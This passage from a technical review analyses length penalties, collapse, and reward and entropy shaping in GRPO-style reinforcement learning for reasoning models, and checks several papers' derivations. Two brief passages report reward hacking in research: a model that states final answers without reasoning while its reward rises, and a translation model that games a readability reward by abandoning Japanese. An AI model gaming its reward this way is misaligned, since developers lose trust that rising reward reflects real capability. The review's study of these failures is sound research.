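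The cancellation is only approximate in practice because of the small constant in the denominator. Chang and colleagues show that, for groups of correct answers, the coefficient cancels only when the spread of the rewards is much larger than this constant. With $\beta=0.01$, the four lengths above, measured as fractions of the limit, give a spread of about 0.00027, so a constant of 0.0001 would reduce the advantages by about a quarter.

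The harder a problem is for the model, the more often all sixteen answers in a group are wrong. This almost never happens when the model solves the problem 70 percent of the time, but it happens in 2.8 percent of groups at a success rate of 20 percent and in 44 percent at a success rate of 5 percent. The pressure to be brief therefore comes from problems the model can barely solve, where it may need its reasoning most.

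A single all-wrong group could also have had an unusually large influence in this study. Lee and colleagues used Hugging Face's training library, which requires the number of responses per update to be a multiple of the group size, according to its documentation, *GRPO Trainer*. With the batch settings they list, each GPU contributes eight responses, so an update would cover one prompt with two GPUs and four prompts with eight. They do not give the number of GPUs, but if they used eight or fewer, one all-wrong group would make up at least a quarter of an update.

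$\alpha$ also cancels when every answer is correct. If the model solves a problem 95 percent of the time, 44 percent of its groups for that problem contain no wrong answer, and in those groups the brevity bonus alone determines the advantages. All five runs of the $\beta$ experiment had this pressure toward shorter answers. A model that starts at 88.8 percent on MATH-500 probably produces far more all-correct groups than all-wrong ones. Training on correctness alone shortened responses much less, to 4,091 tokens after 1,000 steps, and accuracy stayed at 88.8 percent. The bonus for short correct answers may therefore be enough to explain why responses shrank in every run, including the one that collapsed with $\beta=0$.

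### Why the advantages cannot diverge

Lee and colleagues go further and argue that all-wrong groups cause explosive updates. As the policy learns to write wrong answers of nearly equal length, they reason, the standard deviation approaches zero and the advantages grow without limit. But the differences in the numerator shrink along with the standard deviation. If one reward lies a distance $d$ above the mean, the other $G-1$ rewards must together lie $d$ below it. Their squared distances are smallest when they share this deficit equally, which gives

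$$G\sigma^2\ \ge\ d^2+\frac{d^2}{G-1}=\frac{G\,d^2}{G-1},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d}{\sigma}\le\sqrt{G-1}.$$

The same limit holds for a reward below the mean, and for a group of 16 it is 3.87. Even without a length penalty, GRPO gives the only correct answer in such a group an advantage of exactly this size.

The paper's proof considers a group of two wrong answers. It derives an advantage of $|\Delta\ell|/(2\sigma_\ell)$, where $\Delta\ell$ is the difference between the two lengths, and lets $\sigma_\ell$ go to zero. But with two responses, $\sigma_\ell$ is always half of $|\Delta\ell|$, so the advantage is 1 no matter how close the lengths are. The small constant in the denominator brings it below 1 when the lengths are nearly equal. The library also limits the overall size of the gradient in each update by default.

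The warning sign that Lee and colleagues found is also evidence against an explosion. In the runs that collapsed, the share of groups whose rewards were all equal rose above 0.5 about 200 steps before accuracy fell, while in stable runs it stayed below 0.35. These groups contribute nothing to the update. With a continuous length term, all sixteen rewards in a group can be equal only if the reasoning lengths are equal too, for instance because every response skipped its reasoning.

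Lee and colleagues also argue that penalties with a threshold are safe because the reward is flat on either side of the threshold, so its derivative with respect to length is zero there. But the policy gradient uses only the reward of each sampled response, not that derivative. If each of the four wrong answers above loses $\beta$ when it exceeds 1,100 tokens, their advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1, again for any positive $\beta$. A threshold may still be safer because the penalty stops pushing the model toward shorter responses once they are all below it.

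A continuous length term has no such stopping point under GRPO. Sixteen answers spread between 100 and 110 tokens receive the same advantages as sixteen spread proportionally between 1,000 and 1,100, apart from the effect of the small constant, so the pressure to be brief doesn't weaken as responses get shorter. By the time accuracy falls, the policy may rarely produce the longer responses that training would have to reinforce to restore it. This explanation doesn't depend on divergence, but nobody has tested it separately from the others.

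### Which wrong answers did the reward penalise?

The reward Lee and colleagues print does not match their analysis. A wrong answer earns $-\beta(1-\ell/L)$, which is most negative when $\ell$ is small. With $\beta=0.10$, a wrong answer that uses a tenth of the limit loses 0.09, and one that uses nine tenths loses 0.01. Training on this reward would encourage longer wrong answers. When every answer in a group is wrong, $\beta$ still cancels but the advantages change sign, so the 1,400-token answer gets 1.34 and the 800-token answer gets −1.34.

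The appendix repeats the formula for all three positive values of $\beta$, which makes it harder to dismiss as a misprint. As printed there, ReCut, another published reward in the comparison, also penalises short wrong answers most. The paper treats six of the printed rewards as penalising wrong answers by length, but only GRPO+LP, which subtracts $0.3\,\ell/L$ from the reward of every response, penalises long ones more. It ended at 68.0 percent on MATH-500 with 561 tokens per response. Lee and colleagues list it as equivalent to $\beta=0.3$, but in their general formula it corresponds to $\beta=-0.3$, apart from a constant that GRPO subtracts anyway.

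No later version of the paper or public code appears to settle which reward the training runs used, but the timing of the collapses hints that they used the printed one. At step 400, responses averaged 2,879 tokens with $\beta=0.01$, 3,366 with $\beta=0.05$ and 3,874 with $\beta=0.10$, and the runs collapsed at around steps 600, 800 and 1,000 respectively. Responses shortened more slowly with a larger $\beta$. The printed reward would have this effect because it favours longer wrong answers, while a penalty on long wrong answers should do the opposite. Lee and colleagues attribute the order of the collapses to fluctuations early in training. They may be right, because the two runs with $\beta=0$ already differed by 1,900 tokens at step 400.

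If the runs used the reward in the analysis, the $\beta$ experiment is consistent with the cancellation argument, though it included only three runs. If they used the printed reward, the model stopped reasoning even though training favoured longer wrong answers, and the most likely cause is the bonus for short correct answers. In either case, the experiment shows that a brevity bonus of 0.3 can lead to collapse, but not that penalising wrong answers caused it.

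### Collapse in other models

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one small model with few random seeds. They also trained it with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones, so training all the weights might give different results. Other studies help show which of these conditions matter.

A collapse does not require a small model or a penalty on wrong answers. Dai, Liu and Si (2025), in *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-8B with a length penalty that applied only to correct answers, while every wrong answer received a reward of 0. An early version of the model kept its average accuracy over five benchmarks while using 55 percent as many tokens as the original, but accuracy began to fall after about 40 steps. After longer training, the score on MATH-500 had fallen from 93.4 to 86.0 percent, and responses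 had shrunk from 5,577 tokens to 507. The score on AIME 2024 had fallen from 74.1 to 32.1 percent. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the same model lost less than one point while using about a tenth of the tokens, so a developer who tested only easy problems could have missed the damage.

A rising reward can also hide the fact that a model has stopped reasoning. In *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with several published length rewards and saw two kinds of failure. Under one reward, responses became drastically shorter while the measured reward kept rising, and the model began stating final answers without working them out, which they classify as reward hacking. That model scored 63.4 percent on MATH-500, compared with 78.2 for ordinary GRPO. Under ALP, which penalizes length in both wrong and correct answers, reward and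 length fell together. Chen and colleagues also saw collapses in some of the baselines they compared with CANON.

Nohara and colleagues used the same ALP penalty on Qwen3-1.7B, the model that Lee and colleagues studied, also with 16 responses per prompt, and reported no collapse. Their training may have avoided one because it lasted only 180 steps and used the filter from the DAPO algorithm. Chang and colleagues describe this filter as discarding groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, which are the groups where the coefficient cancels. Nobody has yet tested the cancellation argument directly by running the configurations of Lee and colleagues with and without such a filter.

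Nohara and colleagues also saw length and accuracy fall together without a length penalty. In a preliminary run on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, they made many small updates from each batch of responses, so the policy drifted from the one that had generated them. Making a single update per batch fixed the problem. Some apparent damage from a length penalty may therefore come from unstable training that the penalty worsens or merely coincides with.

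Length penalties can also fail by making responses longer. Song, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Overthinking through Reasoning Shaping*, added a published length penalty to the training of a 14-billion-parameter model with REINFORCE, and average responses grew from 3,513 to 5,009 tokens while accuracy fell by a point. The penalised model had broken its reasoning into many very short steps, 142 per response instead of 27. Song and colleagues attribute this to a penalty that counts tokens without distinguishing useful steps from redundant ones. Lee and colleagues propose a remedy, ACOER, that instead changes which responses the length term applies to, as does DDCA, from *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026).

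## Length penalties limited to correct answers and easier problems

Developers who still want shorter answers can limit where a length penalty applies. Some methods compare lengths only among correct answers, so a wrong answer gains nothing by being short. Others weaken the penalty on problems the model often fails, where it may need long reasoning. In *Think Dense, Not Long*, Peng, Ouyang and colleagues proposed DDCA (Dynamic Decoupled Conditional Advantage), which does both.

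### How DDCA works

DDCA computes one advantage for accuracy and another for length, and combines them:

$$A_i=A_i^{\text{acc}}-\beta A_i^{\text{len}}.$$

The accuracy advantage is the outcome reward minus RLOO's leave-one-out baseline. The length advantage takes four steps.

1. DDCA takes the $n$ correct responses in a group of $N$ and standardises their lengths: $z_i=(\ell_i-\mu_C)/\sigma_C$, where $\mu_C$ and $\sigma_C$ are the mean and standard deviation of the correct responses' lengths.
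2. A sigmoid function, $r_i=1/(1+e^{-z_i})$, turns each result into a number between 0 and 1. A correct response of average length gets 0.5, and even an extremely long one stays below 1.
3. DDCA subtracts the average $r$ of the other correct responses.
4. It multiplies the difference by the pass rate $n/N$, which is low on hard problems.

Wrong responses have a length advantage of 0. Suppose two of eight responses are correct, one with 2,000 tokens and one with 4,000. Their sigmoid values are 0.27 and 0.73, so step 3 gives −0.46 and 0.46, and multiplying by the pass rate of 0.25 gives −0.12 and 0.12. With $\beta=0.2$, the shorter response has a total advantage of 0.88 and the longer one 0.83. If all eight responses are correct, four of each length, the totals are 0.05 for the shorter responses and −0.05 for the longer ones. The difference due to length has roughly doubled, and length now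 determines which responses training favours.

Because DDCA standardises lengths, it keeps pushing for shorter answers however short they already are, as a continuous length penalty does under GRPO.

### Does a shared baseline punish correct answers?

Peng and colleagues justify comparing only correct answers with an argument they call baseline dilution. They consider a plain penalty that gives a correct response $1-\gamma\ell$ and a wrong one 0. If $n$ of $G$ responses are correct and the correct ones have average length $\bar L$, the group's mean reward is $\frac nG(1-\gamma\bar L)$. Subtracting it gives a correct response the advantage

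$$A_i=\Big(1-\frac nG\Big)-\gamma\Big(\ell_i-\frac nG\bar L\Big).$$

The last bracket compares the response's length with $\frac nG\bar L$, which is smaller than the average length of the correct responses. Peng and colleagues conclude that wrong answers lower the baseline and exaggerate the penalty, especially when few answers are correct.

The formula supports only part of this. For a correct response of average length, it reduces to

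$$A=\Big(1-\frac nG\Big)(1-\gamma\bar L).$$

Without a penalty, a correct response would have an advantage of $1-n/G$, so the penalty weakens the push towards correct answers. But the difference in advantage between two correct responses is $-\gamma(\ell_i-\ell_j)$, which doesn't depend on $n/G$. Wrong answers in the group therefore don't widen the gap between a long correct answer and a short one.

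The table shows three groups of eight. In each group, half the correct answers are 2,000 tokens long and half are 4,000. The penalty is 0.1 per 1,000 tokens. The advantages in the first two columns are calculated by subtracting only the mean, as in Dr. GRPO.

| Correct answers | Response | No penalty | Penalty | Penalty, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 | Short, correct | 0.750 | 0.625 | 2.03 |
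| | Long, correct | 0.750 | 0.425 | 1.38 |
| | Wrong | −0.250 | −0.175 | −0.57 |
| 6 of 8 | Short, correct | 0.250 | 0.275 | 0.87 |
| | Long, correct | 0.250 | 0.075 | 0.24 |
| | Wrong | −0.750 | −0.525 | −1.67 |
| 8 of 8 | Short, correct | 0 | 0.100 | 1.00 |
| | Long, correct | 0 | −0.100 | −1.00 |

Subtracting only the mean leaves a gap of 0.2 between short and long correct answers in every group. The penalty lowers the average advantage of correct answers by 30 percent in both mixed groups, from 0.75 to 0.525 and from 0.25 to 0.175. GRPO reverses nearly all of this drop because it also divides by the standard deviation, which the penalty shrinks by about the same proportion. In the first group, the average advantage of a correct answer is 1.71 under GRPO, compared with 1.73 without a penalty. Peng and colleagues tested the plain penalty with GRPO, so dilution can explain little of its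 poor results.

Correct answers face a bigger problem when nearly every answer in the group is correct. The formula makes a correct response's advantage negative when

$$\ell_i>\frac{1-n/G}{\gamma}+\frac nG\bar L.$$

In the example, the limit is 8,250 tokens when two of the eight answers are correct, 4,750 when six are correct, and 3,000, the average length, when all eight are correct. The plain penalty therefore discourages long correct answers most readily on easy problems, while Peng and colleagues expected the damage on hard ones.

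### What DDCA achieved

Peng and colleagues trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters on 2,470 competition problems and tested them on GSM8K, MATH-500 and two harder competition sets, AMC 2023 and AIME 2025. The table gives average accuracy in percent, followed by average tokens. ThinkPrune, an earlier method, trains with a length limit, here 4,000 tokens.

| Training | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | DeepScaleR-1.5B |
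|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0 / 6,612 | 72.5 / 4,522 |
| RLOO, correctness only | 68.1 / 6,061 | 72.5 / 4,182 |
| Plain length penalty | 64.6 / 4,747 | 68.3 / 2,981 |
| ThinkPrune | 66.7 / 4,590 | 72.1 / 3,824 |
| DDCA | 68.5 / 4,908 | 72.2 / 3,095 |

On the first model, DDCA used 19 percent fewer tokens than RLOO and was 0.4 points more accurate. On DeepScaleR, which had already gone through reinforcement learning, DDCA used 26 percent fewer tokens, but accuracy did not rise. DDCA was far more accurate than the plain penalty at nearly the same length on both models.

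The plain penalty lowered accuracy most on GSM8K, the easiest test. The first model scored 85.1 percent there after RLOO but 76.1 percent with the penalty, when it wrote only 421 tokens per answer. This drop accounts for nearly two thirds of the difference in average accuracy between the two runs. On AIME 2025, the penalty lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. This pattern fits the sign change on easy problems better than baseline dilution.

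Peng and colleagues also removed parts of DDCA one at a time. Without scaling by the pass rate, accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 26.5 to 21.9 percent, while MATH-500 hardly changed. When they computed the length advantage over the whole group instead of only the correct answers, the model scored 25.4 percent on AIME 2025 and 86.5 percent on MATH-500, compared with 26.5 and 86.2 percent for full DDCA. It also shortened its answers less, to 3,973 tokens on MATH-500 instead of 3,248. If wrong answers exaggerated the length penalty, this version should have produced shorter answers than full DDCA. Peng and colleagues say of this result that wrong answers weaken the length signal, which contradicts their earlier argument.

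The leave-one-out baseline may be part of the reason. It multiplies the reward gap between two correct responses by $n/(n-1)$ when it averages over only the $n$ correct responses, and by $N/(N-1)$ when it averages over all $N$ responses. With two of eight correct, these factors are 2 and 1.14, so averaging over only the correct responses strengthens the length comparison.

The AIME results are uncertain because the set has only 30 problems, each attempted 16 times. In a separate test of $\beta$ at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 24.9 to 23.1 percent as $\beta$ rose. The highest of these scores is below the 26.5 percent in the main results and about equal to RLOO's 25.0 percent.

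### Correct answers with negative advantages

Other developers have encountered the sign change in practice. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 model, describes a length rule that applied only to correct answers on selected prompts. A correct answer earned 1 if it was no longer than the median correct answer in its group, and $1-\lambda$ otherwise. With $\lambda=0.5$ and half the correct answers above the median length, those longer answers all get a negative advantage once more than two thirds of the group is correct.

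As Metis improved, more prompts passed that threshold. Training then discouraged valid solutions of 1,200 to 3,000 tokens, which Metis's developers blame for a decline in the model. Their fix sets any negative advantage of a correct answer to zero. Short correct answers still gain probability, so training still favours brevity somewhat. The developers had already finished training the reasoning model and did not repeat the run with the fix.

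*Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (Tan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) had already used a similar safeguard in its method, DEPO. Like DDCA, DEPO standardises lengths among correct answers. Its penalty grows with the number of correct answers in the group, from 0.036 per standard deviation when one of eight answers is correct to 0.160 when all eight are. If a correct answer still has a negative advantage, DEPO raises that advantage to the smallest positive one in the group. It also gives less weight to tokens after the first correct answer within a response.

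On a model with 7 billion parameters, DEPO averaged 71.1 percent accuracy over four mathematics tests with 4,656 tokens per response, while GRPO without a length penalty averaged 71.3 percent with 7,263 tokens. Tan and colleagues also tested a version that kept the length penalty and the safeguard that keeps the advantages of correct answers positive, but no longer reduced the weight of later tokens. Its accuracy fell to 68.9 percent, slightly below the untrained model's 69.3 percent, so the safeguard was not enough to stop the length penalty from lowering accuracy.

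Developers disagree about how to treat wrong answers. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) multiplies the penalty on correct but overlong answers by the pass rate, but applies the full penalty to wrong ones. The penalty applies only near the maximum length, so it does not encourage shortening answers well below the limit. *ERR+* (2026) gives short correct answers a bonus and short wrong answers nothing, but penalises long answers of both kinds. The $\beta$ experiment did not settle whether length terms on wrong answers cause collapse, so it offers little guidance on which design is safer.

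### ACOER adjusts the penalty during training

The pass rate in DDCA adjusts the penalty from one problem to the next. ACOER (Adaptive Correct-Only Efficiency Reward), the remedy that Lee and colleagues propose for collapse, adjusts it over time. Apart from a constant for correct formatting, a wrong answer earns 0 and a correct one earns

$$r=1+\alpha_t\,\frac{\log\big(1+5(1-\ell/B_t)\big)}{\log 6}.$$

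The length budget $B_t$ is 85 percent of a running average of correct answers' reasoning lengths, with a minimum of 512 tokens. A correct answer below the budget earns a bonus, and one above it loses reward.

The formula as printed fails for many ordinary answers because the logarithm is undefined once $\ell$ reaches 1.2 times the budget. The budget is 85 percent of the average length, so this happens only 2 percent above the average. Lee and colleagues presumably cap the term in their code, but they do not mention a cap.

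They introduced the moving budget because a fixed limit gives larger bonuses as answers shrink, which they feared would shorten answers too far. But training responds to differences between rewards, and under the fixed limit in their earlier experiments, cutting 100 tokens always changed the reward by the same amount. With the moving budget and a given $\alpha_t$, the same cut changes the reward five times as much when answers average 1,000 tokens as when they average 5,000. The budget falls as the model's answers get shorter, and it does not slow their decline until the budget reaches 512 tokens.

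The main safeguard is the weight $\alpha_t$, which starts at 0.02 and can begin to change after 200 steps. ACOER compares recent training accuracy with its value 100 steps earlier. The weight shrinks by 5 percent if accuracy has fallen by 2 points or more, and otherwise grows by 2 percent, always staying between 0.01 and 0.50. If it changes at every step, it could grow from its starting value to the upper limit in 163 steps. It would never shrink if accuracy fell by 1.9 points every 100 steps. Reducing the weight also has little effect in groups where every answer is correct, because the weight cancels out there.

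ACOER still shortened responses with little loss of accuracy in its one reported run on Qwen3-1.7B. After 1,200 steps, the model scored 88.4 percent on MATH-500 with an average of 2,134 tokens, compared with 88.8 percent and 5,553 tokens before training. The fixed bonus run that did not collapse scored 84.4 percent at about the same length. On the easiest of the benchmark's five levels, ACOER cut the average from 2,814 tokens to 603 without losing accuracy.

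On the hardest level, accuracy fell from 78.4 to 74.6 percent (from 105 to 100 correct answers out of 134) as answers shrank from 8,404 tokens to 3,986. The model solved one more problem on each of the three middle levels. On AIME 2025, accuracy rose from 30.0 to 36.7 percent, a gain of two problems out of 30. One of the two runs with a fixed bonus also avoided collapse, so a single successful run cannot show that ACOER prevents collapse. Lee and colleagues report no results for the moving budget alone or the adjustable weight alone.

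### Normalising each reward separately

DDCA computes separate advantages for accuracy and length before combining them. Standard GRPO adds the rewards first and divides by the standard deviation of the total, so the reward that varies most has the most influence. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that for uncorrelated rewards and large groups, the correlation between reward $k$ and the final advantage is $\sigma_k/\sigma$, where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of that reward and $\sigma$ is that of the total. If two such rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98. Standardising each reward before adding them makes both correlations 0.71.

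Ichihara and colleagues saw this imbalance when they trained Llama-3.2-3B to translate English into easy-to-read Japanese. One reward measured translation quality and the other measured readability, which varied more in the training run they plotted. Under GRPO, the model raised its readability score by avoiding difficult Japanese words, and eventually stopped writing Japanese at all. A separate language model preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's 35.6 percent of the time. When they standardised each reward separately, that figure was 68.8 percent.

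Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, use the same calculation, with an optional weight $w_k$ for each reward:

$$A_i=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i}-\operatorname{mean}(r_k)}{\operatorname{std}(r_k)}.$$

GDPO then standardises the sums over the whole training batch. The GDPO paper argues that adding rewards before standardising them discards information. Suppose a group has two responses, each of which can earn one point for correctness and one for length. If one response earns nothing, GRPO gives the pair the same advantages whether the other earns one point or two. GDPO makes the advantages twice as large when the other earns two.

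GDPO does not recover every distinction that GRPO loses, though. Liu, Dong and colleagues also give an example with three responses whose correctness rewards are 1, 1, 0 and whose length rewards are 0, 0, 1. The totals are equal, so GRPO gives all three responses an advantage of zero. With equal weights, GDPO does too, contrary to what they write. Each length reward is 1 minus the correctness reward, so the standardised values are exact opposites and cancel.

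Separate normalisation can also penalise an overlong correct answer heavily. If eight of the 16 responses in a group are correct and only one response, a correct one, exceeds the length limit, GRPO gives that response and each wrong answer the same advantage, −0.88. Before the batch step, GDPO gives the long correct response −2.87 and each wrong answer −0.74. The long response scores so low because a rare failure on the length reward lies many standard deviations below the mean. If a response can earn the length reward only when it is correct, GDPO gives the long correct response 0.12 and each wrong answer −1.88.

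Experiments on DeepSeek-R1-7B support this restriction. The length reward was 1 for responses of at most 4,000 tokens and 0 for longer ones. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2024, followed by the percentage of responses over the limit. Before training, accuracy was 55.4 percent, and 85.6 percent of responses were over the limit.

| Length reward | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| For any short response | 50.2 / 2.1 | 53.1 / 0.2 |
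| For short correct responses only | 53.3 / 29.2 | 57.7 / 12.3 |

Limiting the length reward to correct answers raised accuracy under both algorithms, but it also let more responses exceed the length limit. Only GDPO with the restricted reward beat the untrained model. Reducing the weight of the unrestricted length reward worked less well. The share of overlong responses hardly changed when the weight was cut to 0.75 or 0.5 of its original value, and clearly rose only at 0.25.

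Dropping GRPO's division altogether is not a reliable alternative. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the required format. Over five runs, 81 percent of responses had the right format under GDPO and 76 percent under GRPO, but none did under GRPO without the division. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so the correctness reward may have outweighed the format reward.

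Rewards for individual reasoning steps raise the same difficulty. *Process Advantage Signal Shaping* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "channel contamination" for the problem that arises when GRPO normalises step, outcome and format rewards together. Its method standardises the three separately in each group, and it improved accuracy on mathematics and on questions that require several facts. The method also changes how credit is spread over steps and corrects for length, so the gain cannot be attributed to separate normalisation alone.

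Separate normalisation has spread to other tasks. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses GDPO to train a model that searches for information, and *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) standardises step and outcome rewards separately for models that operate software through a graphical interface. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) instead adds weighted outcome and step rewards before computing advantages, so attempts with the same outcome are ranked only by their step rewards.

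## Bonuses for uncertain tokens

A length term treats all the tokens of a response alike, but entropy varies from token to token. For example, a model may be almost certain how to finish an equation but quite uncertain what to try next. *Reasoning with Exploration* (Cheng, Huang et al., 2025) proposed giving extra weight to the uncertain tokens. The method adds one line of code to GRPO or PPO, and several later papers on entropy compare their methods with it.

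### Where a model is uncertain

Cheng and colleagues first measured entropy in answers to mathematics problems written by Qwen2.5-7B, a base model without reinforcement learning. Pivotal words such as "first", "because" and "however" had higher entropy than other words. The researchers also searched for words such as "verify" and "check" to find sentences in which the model checked its own work, and these sentences had higher entropy too.

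They also looked at behaviour that was rare before training. They converted each sentence the model wrote after reinforcement learning into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured its distance from the five most similar sentences the model wrote before reinforcement learning. The most distant 10 percent also had higher entropy than the rest. A smaller reasoning model showed the same three patterns on programming problems.

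These are correlations, and some would exist even if the uncertain tokens contributed nothing to the solution. A word like "however" usually opens a clause, where many continuations make sense, so its entropy would be high regardless. The averages also pool correct and wrong answers. They show that entropy is high when a model changes direction, but the model may be starting a new approach or failing to make progress.

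### The bonus and its cap

In the published code, the new advantage of a token is

$$A'_t=A_t+\min\Big(\alpha H_t,\ \frac{|A_t|}{\kappa}\Big),$$

where $H_t$ is the entropy at that position. Cheng and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.4 for GRPO and 0.1 for PPO, and $\kappa$ to 2 for both. The second term in the bracket caps the bonus at half the size of the original advantage, so the bonus can never change the advantage's sign. The code also detaches the entropy from the gradient. It treats $H_t$ as a fixed number and ignores how a change in the model's parameters would change it.

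With an entropy of 2, $\alpha H_t$ is 0.8, which exceeds the cap of 0.5 for an advantage of ±1, so the bonus is 0.5. An advantage of +1 becomes +1.5, and −1 becomes −0.5. The equation printed in the paper also divides $\alpha H_t$ by $\kappa$, which would give a bonus of 0.4 and advantages of +1.4 and −0.6. *DEEPPLANNER* (Fan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses the same bonus to train a model for online research and prints the formula as it appears in the code.

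| Probabilities at the position | Entropy | Advantage +1 becomes | Advantage −1 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token at 97%, three at 1% | 0.17 | +1.07 | −0.93 |
| Two tokens at 50% | 0.69 | +1.28 | −0.72 |
| Many plausible tokens | 2.00 | +1.50 | −0.50 |

Because the bonus is never negative, it reinforces uncertain tokens more strongly in correct answers and reduces their penalty in wrong ones. When a group's answers are all right or all wrong, the cap is zero and there is no bonus, so it cannot dominate the update for that group as a length penalty can.

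### How a bonus for uncertainty can reduce it

The effect of reinforcing a token on entropy depends on how likely the token already was. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 60, 20, 10 and 10 percent, which gives an entropy of 1.09. If training raises the first to 70 percent and shrinks the others in proportion, entropy falls to 0.92. If training instead raises one of the 10 percent tokens to 20 percent, entropy rises to 1.18.

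Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, derive an approximate probability threshold of $e^{-H}$, which is 34 percent here. Reinforcing a token above the threshold lowers entropy, and reinforcing one below it raises entropy. Penalising a token does the reverse. Sampling mostly draws likely tokens, so reinforcement lowers entropy more often than it raises it. Entropy fell quickly when Hao and colleagues trained only on correct answers and stayed high when they trained only on wrong ones. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also attributes most of the fall in entropy to tokens with positive advantages.

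Cheng and colleagues' bonus enlarges positive advantages and shrinks negative ones, and for likely tokens both changes reduce entropy. After 2,000 steps, average entropy was 0.34 in their baseline and 0.17 with the bonus. They consider this drop intended, because the bonus shrinks as the model becomes confident at its decision points, and training then stops encouraging them. They also don't count 0.17 as a loss of exploration, since entropy fell to 0.03 when they trained without the relaxed clipping limit used in both runs.

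Entropy regularisation, the traditional way to keep a policy exploring, instead adds $\beta\sum_t H_t$ to the training objective and computes the gradient of the entropy. The update then flattens the distribution directly, whichever token the model drew. The coefficient $\beta$ is hard to set. In the regularised run by Cheng and colleagues, entropy rose suddenly after step 1,500. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) found that a large coefficient could destabilise the model, while a small one barely slowed the fall in entropy.

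A term in the advantage can reproduce entropy regularisation if it depends on the token drawn. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts from the advantage a multiple of the token's log-probability, measured relative to the average at that position, and shows that this is equivalent to an explicit entropy bonus. The subtraction raises the probability of unlikely tokens relative to likely ones. The bonus of Cheng and colleagues cannot have this effect, because entropy is the same for every token the model might draw at a given position.

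Like any baseline, the entropy bonus would leave the average update unchanged if there were no cap or clipping. In the example with an entropy of 2, the gap between a right and a wrong answer is 2 both before and after the bonus. The cap alters this gap only when correct and wrong answers have advantages of different sizes. For a token with an entropy of 3, GRPO gives these results:

| Correct answers | Advantages without bonus | Advantages with bonus | Change in the gap |
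|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 | 1.73 and −0.58 | 2.60 and −0.29 | +25% |
| 4 of 8 | 1.00 and −1.00 | 1.50 and −0.50 | none |
| 6 of 8 | 0.58 and −1.73 | 0.87 and −0.87 | −25% |

Below an entropy of about 0.72, the gap does not change in any of the three groups. So apart from clipping, the main systematic effect of the bonus is to give harder problems more weight at very uncertain tokens.

Updates can lower entropy even when they favour no choice on average. If two tokens are equally likely and training strengthens whichever one the model samples, each token's probability still averages 50 percent over many repetitions. But each update makes the split uneven, which lowers entropy. This may explain part of the fall in entropy that Cheng and colleagues measured. Clipping may also have contributed, since they made 16 updates from each batch of responses.

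### Accuracy with one attempt and with many

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and its mathematical version, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with eight answers per problem and a reward of 1 or −1. They also tried Llama models, but those stopped writing out their reasoning within a few iterations of ordinary GRPO or PPO. The table gives two scores in percent. Pass@1 is the average accuracy of a single attempt. Pass@K is the share of problems the model solves at least once in K attempts, where K is 256 for AIME, 128 for AMC 2023 and 16 for MATH-500.

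| Training | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 2.2 / 50.0 | 5.2 / 66.7 | 28.3 / 90.4 | 54.4 / 88.8 |
| GRPO | 10.7 / 50.0 | 11.9 / 46.7 | 55.6 / 91.6 | 55.3 / 65.4 |
| GRPO with bonus | 11.8 / 53.3 | 12.6 / 56.7 | 57.8 / 91.6 | 58.5 / 74.0 |
| PPO | 7.9 / 43.3 | 14.2 / 46.7 | 51.8 / 85.5 | 57.9 / 68.4 |
| PPO with bonus | 11.7 / 56.7 | 16.8 / 50.0 | 56.1 / 88.0 | 60.9 / 75.2 |
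| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B** | 4.4 / 50.7 | 10.7 / 70.0 | 34.4 / 90.0 | 47.5 / 88.6 |
| GRPO | 16.3 / 57.4 | 30.9 / 83.3 | 66.9 / 92.8 | 83.0 / 94.6 |
| GRPO with bonus | 17.6 / 63.6 | 33.7 / 80.0 | 69.8 / 95.2 | 83.1 / 94.8 |

The bonus raised Pass@1 in all twelve comparisons, by 2.3 points on average. Pass@K rose in ten and fell in one. Without the bonus, GRPO lowered the share of MATH-500 problems that Qwen2.5-7B solved at least once in 16 attempts from 88.8 percent to 65.4 percent. The bonus recovered about a third of that loss. On AIME 2025, the bonus raised the same model's score slightly above that of the untrained model, by one problem out of 30 with GRPO and two with PPO.

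However, the baseline on Qwen2.5-7B looks weak, because GRPO improved the model's Pass@1 on MATH-500 by less than a point. In *Beyond High-Entropy Exploration*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025; not the CANON team) raised the same model from 53.4 to 76.8 percent with ordinary GRPO, though they used different training problems and sampled less randomly during testing. Part of the gain from the bonus may therefore come from repairing a poor training run.

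The bonus did better than entropy regularisation on most measures. With GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B, it had higher Pass@K on all four benchmarks and higher Pass@1 on three. The exception was AIME 2024, where Pass@1 was 16.0 percent with regularisation and 12.6 percent with the bonus.

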